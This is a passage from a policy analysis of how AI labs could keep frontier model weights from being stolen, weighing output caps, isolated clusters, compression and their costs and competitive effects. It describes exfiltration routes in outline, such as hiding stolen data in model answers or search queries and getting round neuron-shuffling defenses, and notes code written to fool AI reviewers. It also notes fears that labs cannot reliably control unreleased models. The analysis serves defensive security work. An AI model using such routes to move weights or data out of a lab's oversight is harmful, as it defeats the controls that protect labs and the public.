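A cautious lab would set the cap at 5% of the effective size, which is 10 gigabytes a year. That allows 144 tokens per second, enough for about three replies at a time.

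### Why more sites don't solve the problem

RAND lets a lab have several protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights, and applies the cap to each system separately. Ten sites could serve ten times as many customers, but an attacker could also steal a different tenth of the weights from each. The time needed to steal 200 gigabytes would then fall from two years to 73 days.

RAND also says a protected system can be as small as a single device. Suppose a lab had 5,000 capped units, each with a full copy of the weights. Together they could send out 7.2 million tokens per second, close to the estimate for OpenAI's developer traffic. An attacker who controlled all 5,000 could copy the full 2 terabytes in 35 hours.

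A lab would normally install the same software at all its sites, so one flaw or malicious update could let an attacker into all of them. Breaking into many sites would be harder than breaking into one if different people ran them with different software. With the same software everywhere, the lab has to divide the original cap among its sites to keep the same protection, so adding sites doesn't let it serve more customers.

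One defense is to make the stolen pieces hard to combine. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that a lab can shuffle the order of a model's neurons without changing its answers. If each site uses a different order, a piece from one site doesn't fit a piece from another. An attacker can get around this by sorting the neurons into a standard order at every site before copying them, but the sorting takes extra work on each machine and gives the lab more chances to notice.

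### The dispute over output caps

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether output caps work and how much they burden legitimate users. The figures above suggest that each side is right about a different kind of system. A cap places little burden on users when a few people need short results from a very large model, but a cap tight enough for SL4 would effectively shut down a service with a billion users.

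Redwood Research made an early and detailed case for caps. It expected a lab's best model to produce, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. Redwood argued that a lab expecting to generate far more text than the model had read in training would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. It warned that this applies less to cheaper models designed for heavy use.

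Actual traffic seems to be near the unfavorable end of that range. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A year's text is therefore several hundred times the size of the weights. A cap just high enough for this traffic would delay a thief by only about a day.

A reader of the post raised the good objection that an attacker who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and surely be noticed. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to take a small share of the traffic or hide data in genuine answers, where users might notice odd wording. If 5% of the traffic could go missing unnoticed, stealing 2 terabytes would take 40 days and stealing 200 gigabytes would take four. A loose cap therefore gives monitoring some time to detect the theft, though much less than RAND's figures would.

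Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force attackers to break into the building. He gave a 60% chance that caps would be at least a useful line of defense.

Even a tight cap on outgoing data doesn't protect small secrets, such as encryption keys or a description of the model's architecture. At 3.2 kilobytes per second, an intruder can send out the architecture description in minutes. The cap also doesn't stop an intruder from running the model inside the cluster and sending out its answers. Redwood considers this less harmful than losing the weights, because the lab may eventually detect the intruder and cut off access.

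### Sending less text

Much of what a model writes doesn't need to leave the cluster. Current models often write long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it at the boundary. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, this reduces the output leaving the cluster tenfold. Redwood adds that when a model drafts several answers, only the best one has to leave. If the reasoning stays in the cluster, the systems that check it for signs of misuse need to be there too.

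The lab can compress the remaining text with a small model that it wouldn't mind losing. Identical copies inside and outside the cluster predict each next token, and the cluster sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token that the small model considers 90% likely takes about 0.15 bits to send, while sending its number in the vocabulary would take 17.6 bits. Weights are much harder to compress than text, so tightening the cap slows customers less than it slows a thief.

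The next table applies Rinberg and colleagues' measured compression rates to 1 terabyte of text a day. It assumes a thief uses the entire connection. The rates come from different kinds of text, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Size after compression | Output per day | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Time to steal 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 terabyte | 2 days | 5 hours |
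| Small model predicts the text | 18% | 180 gigabytes | 11 days | 1.1 days |
| Small model with extra training on the subject | 9% | 90 gigabytes | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Strong model shortens its own answer (math and code) | 3% | 30 gigabytes | 67 days | 6.7 days |
| Strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions | 0.06% to 0.4% | 0.6 to 4 gigabytes | 1.4 to 9 years | 50 to 330 days |

In the last method, a weaker model outside the cluster attempts the task and then asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether its approach is correct, so only ten bits have to leave the cluster. This solved 23% to 72% of the problems the weaker model had failed alone on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues say the method isn't ready for production.

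RAND's 5% cap allows 0.27 gigabytes a day, so none of these methods brings a service of this size under it, but they make a looser cap more useful. If traffic is compressed to 9% of its original size, a thief who uses only 5% of the connection to avoid detection would need 44 days to take 200 gigabytes instead of four, which gives a lab with good monitoring a realistic chance of catching the theft.

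### Isolating only the internal models

Since an isolated cluster isn't suited to serving a mass product, a lab could isolate only the models that the public doesn't use. Its strongest models would do AI research in isolated clusters, while released models would run in shared regions, protected by confidential computing where possible. The draft SL5 standard is written for this kind of lab. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as a lab approaches fully automated AI research, its models will become more valuable for internal research than for serving customers.

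*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for a similar approach, which it calls differential security. Any internal model riskier than the company's best public one would by default get stronger protection, at least enough to stop OC4 attackers. The company could test the stricter rules on these models before extending them to others. OpenAI's safety policy already includes part of this idea, since it requires extra safeguards for models that have reached its "Critical" level of capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not it releases them. According to the same analysis, Anthropic limits output from its systems in the network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

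Such a division could apply to models at both labs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that their unreleased models are far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The article's more than two dozen sources were mainly concerned that the companies couldn't reliably control these models, rather than that someone would steal them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

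Mills also describes a compromise, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through narrower products for science, mathematics and business. This would suit an output cap very well, because the outputs of these products can be both valuable and small. For example, an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Under a 5% cap, a 1-megabyte proof could leave the cluster in about five minutes.

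Everyday research produces far more output. Rinberg et al. estimate that a team receives about 5 gigabytes a week from the models it uses, based on the habits of about 20 colleagues in AI safety. That is 260 gigabytes a year, or 2.6 times the allowance for a 2-terabyte model, and a frontier lab has many such teams. The researchers therefore can't all use the model from ordinary offices over a capped connection.

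Redwood Research proposes giving them computers in a second data center next to the one that holds the weights. Data could move more freely between the two, with a stricter limit on anything leaving the pair. The outer zone of the SL5 draft has a similar purpose. Redwood also suggests discounts for outside customers who do their heavy work in the second data center. That would allow some commercial use but bring their software close to the weights and recreate a small shared cloud.

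### Problems with dividing models by use

A released model may also need SL4 or SL5, because a state may well want to steal a model good enough to attract a billion users. And isolation protects an internal model only until its release. If a lab moves each model to a shared region after six months, the isolated cluster protects a six-month lead. That lead could be very valuable when AI is speeding up AI research, but it is worth much less than permanent protection.

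The division also does little to protect internal versions of public models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models without safeguards among the internal models that may need extra protection. But such a version may have nearly the same weights as the public one, so a thief could steal the public version from the shared region and train away its refusals. Isolation is worthwhile mainly for models with abilities that no public model has.

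AI agents doing research also need to read new papers, install software and search the web. A web search sends data out, so an intruder could hide stolen information in the queries and receive instructions in the results. The SL5 draft prohibits such connections. A lab would instead have to import copies of papers and software and keep them in a physically separate staging area until they pass screening. The screening covers text, code, images, audio and video, and has to catch code written to fool an AI reviewer. People then review some or all of what the automated checks flag. This would seriously delay a lab whose agents need new material all day.

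The ideas behind a model need different protection because they are small enough to fit under any useful cap or in a researcher's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting them from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A lab that wants to protect its research as well as its weights therefore has to isolate many of its researchers too.

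Outside evaluators would need access as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws that require embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like employees'. Anthropic has begun working with some. In an isolated cluster, evaluators would have to pass the same vetting as the staff and do much of their work on site. Amodei also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits could reduce how much automated research labs do in isolated clusters, but they wouldn't make the models less attractive to thieves.

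The hardest problem is that a lab has to choose where to train a model before it knows what the model can do. To deal with this, OpenAI's rule includes models that are forecast to become critical, but forecasts can be wrong. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that some internal models may never be fully evaluated, particularly variants that a few researchers make for their own experiments. It recommends an automated process to check every internal model and flag those that need full testing.

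A lab can easily move a model to a less secure place by carrying a copy out on a drive after testing. Moving it to a more secure place helps only if nobody has copied it yet, and the lab may not know whether anyone has. It is safer to train every potential frontier model in isolation and move it to a shared region only after testing. That requires an isolated cluster large enough for the lab's biggest training runs.

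## What separation costs

An isolated cluster large enough for a lab's biggest training runs would cost more than the same machines in an ordinary cloud, but no one has published an estimate of how much more. The extra cost comes from secure construction, higher prices for separate cloud capacity, idle machines, staff with security clearances, slower research and lost sales. Only construction and sales have public figures, and neither figure measures the extra cost directly.

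### Buildings, cloud prices and staff

Nevo says full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars in funding. An ordinary AI campus can cost that much, so the figure doesn't show how much the security adds. Contractors' prices for secure government rooms are a limited guide, because most of those rooms are offices that need far less power and cooling than a hall of accelerators.

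The building premium probably matters less than it seems, because most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips and servers. If buildings, power and cooling make up 30% of the total cost and security adds 30% to their cost, the whole site costs 9% more. Rebuilding a finished site would cost more than that.

No public price exists for an air-gapped cloud on the scale of a frontier lab. The premium would have to cover a separate copy of the control plane, the people who maintain it, and the provider's profit. It would also include the secure construction, so a lab that rents its isolated cluster would count that expense twice if it added construction separately. Frontier labs already rent whole machines, so dedicated hosts add little to what they pay now.

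No public figure exists for the cost of cleared staff either, but it looks small. A site with 100 guards, technicians and engineers would spend $30 million a year on them if each cost $300,000, while a large cluster costs billions. People who can review a cloud provider's software are scarcer, and assigning them to this takes them away from other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shifted dozens of technical staff, mostly from building and running models, into alignment, security and related work, and plans to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior team leads.

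### Machines that no one else can use

When a customer in a shared region needs fewer machines, the provider can rent the spare ones to someone else. An isolated cluster must have enough machines for its own peak demand, so some sit idle the rest of the time.

Suppose a lab runs four services that each need 100 racks on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To meet demand about 98% of the time, each service needs 140 racks, which is two standard deviations above its average. Run separately, the four services need 560 racks, with average use of 71%. If they share one pool and their demand is unrelated, the fluctuations partly cancel out. The combined standard deviation is 20 × √4 = 40 racks, so the pool needs 480 racks and average use rises to 83%.

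Frontier labs already pay for some idle capacity. According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Anthropic has $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely can't cancel. These commitments also limit how quickly it could move to another host. Separation would add to the idle capacity by dividing the lab's own machines. A lab can use its serving machines for research when customers are asleep, but not if the research has to stay inside an isolated cluster that excludes those machines. Labs don't publish how fully they use their machines, so the size of this loss is unknown.

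### Slower research

Labs also haven't published how much strict isolation would slow their researchers. It depends on how much of the work needs direct access to the weights, because under the SL5 draft only that part has to go through testing and signing before it runs. If a fifth of a team's work needs this access and takes one and a half times as long, the whole takes 10% longer:

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

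If that fifth takes three times as long, the whole takes 40% longer. Screening outside material would also slow work in the outer zone somewhat.

### Sales through other companies' clouds

Many businesses buy AI models through the cloud they already use. In 2025, Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an account of a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. That was 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023.

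Those sales are the most Anthropic could have lost by leaving the two clouds. The real loss would have been smaller, because some customers would have bought directly from Anthropic, and Anthropic would have saved the distribution fees of about 16 cents on each dollar. Ignoring the cost of serving and finding customers, Anthropic would have broken even if 84% of the sales had moved to its own service. If only half had moved, it would have lost about $1.08 billion in sales and saved about $350 million in fees. The net loss of $730 million is about 16% of that year's revenue. The same percentage would be far more money now, because Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

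OpenAI's experience suggests that some customers follow a model to another cloud and others don't. For three years, Amazon's cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models took that business to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). But OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are" and called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser was promoting the new partnership to staff, and neither report gives a figure for the sales OpenAI had missed.

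A cloud provider could keep selling a model and forward customers' requests to a dedicated site that holds the weights. Some customers would object to their data leaving their chosen region, but the lab would keep many of the others. A lab that isolates only its internal models loses none of these sales.

### A worked example

Take a lab that spends $10 billion a year on a cluster in an ordinary cloud and uses 80% of its capacity. The table shows what the same research would cost in an isolated cluster under three sets of assumptions. All the inputs are illustrative.

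| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling, as a share of the yearly cost | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Security premium on that share | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Extra staff, as a share of the yearly cost | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Use of the machines | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| Extra time the research takes | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Yearly cost of the same research** | **$11.0 billion** | **$15.0 billion** | **$30.2 billion** |

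In the middle case, construction adds 9% and staff 2%. If use falls from 80% to 65% because the lab can't pool its spare capacity, each useful hour costs 80 ÷ 65 = 1.23 times as much. Research that takes 10% longer ties up the machines for 10% longer:

$10 billion × (1 + 0.09 + 0.02) × 1.23 × 1.10 ≈ $15 billion

Idle machines account for about $2.6 billion of the extra $5 billion, slower research for $1.4 billion, construction for $0.9 billion and staff for $0.2 billion. The calculation may count some costs twice, because machines can sit idle while researchers wait for approval. It also leaves out the slowdown from confidential computing, which a lab may accept even in an ordinary cloud.

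If these proportions are roughly right, keeping the machines busy saves more money than building cheaper walls would. One long training run can occupy a cluster for months, so a site used mainly for such runs should be closer to the low case. A lab that splits its work among several small isolated clusters, each with its own spare machines, would be closer to the high case.

### Training across several sites

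None of the three cases fits a lab that trains one model across distant data centers. Separation hurts this kind of work most, because Thiergart and colleagues let Weight Enclaves exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted drives. One exchange of updates for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, that exchange would take more than nine years, and ordinary training needs thousands of them a day.

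The simplest alternative is to train at one site, but a run that three equal sites could finish together in 90 days would take one of them 270 days. The lab could use the other two sites for other work, but the model would still be finished six months later. Building one campus large enough for the whole run avoids this delay, provided the lab can get enough electricity in one place and the draft's rules treat the campus as a single facility.

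How much a lab would lose from separation depends on how often it trains a single model across distant sites, which labs generally don't disclose. A lab that already fits each training run on one campus would lose little.

### The competitive argument

If only one lab isolates its models, it bears these costs and its rivals don't. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. By this argument, a careful lab that separates first would fall behind, lose customers and researchers, and leave the best model with a company that protects it less well, making the most dangerous weights easier to steal.

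Cost is a good reason to limit isolation to the most sensitive models, but not to avoid it altogether. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand and about $800 billion in computing commitments. The company could afford an extra $5 billion a year to isolate one cluster, but not a 50% premium on everything it has agreed to rent, which would come to $400 billion.

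Lost time is harder to make up. If research takes 10% longer, a lab finishes about 10.9 months' worth of work in a year and ends it nearly five weeks behind an otherwise equal rival. After three years it would be more than three months behind. American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so even a modest slowdown could erase a lab's lead.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

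Anthropic accepted a delay of about this length in November 2026, when Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic separately paused the release of a finished model until it improves its filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly describes the pretraining delay as a release pause.

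The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

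Isolation could delay progress by more than the few days expected from the pretraining delay, because it would slow research every day, while the pretraining delay happens only once. A better comparison is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept up this wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

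The announcement reveals little about where Anthropic will keep its weights. EconoTimes reports that the company now requires "highly restricted computing environments" for training and running its most sensitive models, which could mean dedicated hosts, a dedicated site or an isolated cluster. Six weeks is far too short to build a secure facility. The other measures in the news reports would work in any cloud. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an effort to replace outside software with the company's own code. Lifland's estimate is about the pace of AI progress and doesn't measure what the delay cost Anthropic or how much safer the weights became.

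The case is more informative about competition. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights, though no law required it to. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, Deutscher reports. This fits Amodei's view that responsible practices spread because job candidates and customers start to ask for them. But OpenAI had its own safety problems that autumn and may have slowed down anyway.

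The pause may not mean much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was just the normal gap between training runs, in which case it required almost no sacrifice, and outsiders can't easily check. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't take steps to slow the frontier unless the whole industry does, except for admitting embedded evaluators.

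### Replies to the competitive argument

A lab can also lose its lead by having its model stolen. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would erase it, isolation that delays the lab by five weeks in a year would preserve more of the lead than it loses if it lowered that year's chance of theft by more than 5 ÷ 39, or about 13 percentage points. The threshold is higher if the theft erases only part of the lead, which is likely, since the weights don't include the lab's staff or its work on the next model. RAND's experts disagreed too much about top-level attacks to show whether isolation would lower the risk that much.

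Theft is probably becoming more attractive to states. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that American labs have made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models by training on the models' answers, so stealing the weights is the obvious alternative. This reply is more convincing for a government than for a lab. A foreign state that stole Anthropic's model wouldn't give it to OpenAI, so Anthropic would keep its position against its closest competitor even as the United States lost its lead.

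Rules that applied to every lab would remove much of the disadvantage of going first. According to Deutscher, Amodei wants outside auditors to stage simulated attacks to test how well labs protect their weights. He also wants the government to block new models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Nevo suggests the government could require or pay for the strongest protections once they exist.

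Such rules would still burden some labs more than others. Google owns its data centers and designs its own chips, so it could isolate a site without negotiating with a data center owner, while Anthropic would have to change its contracts with several suppliers. American rules also wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei answers that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That seems right for a slowdown of five weeks a year, at least for the first few years. But a six-month delay from moving a training run to a single site would use up two thirds of a nine-month lead at once.

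Preparing early makes a later switch cheaper. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for that switch. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't by itself slow AI progress, since a lab can leave them unused until it needs them. In the middle case of the worked example, a lab that built its site to the secure standard but ran it normally would pay about $0.9 billion a year more. It could put off most of the other $4.1 billion, though not the cost of vetting staff in advance, until it activated the restrictions.

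Six months is still a long time when rivals are only a few months apart, so a lab would have to start the switch early, based on a forecast. The option to switch may also not exist in time. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5.
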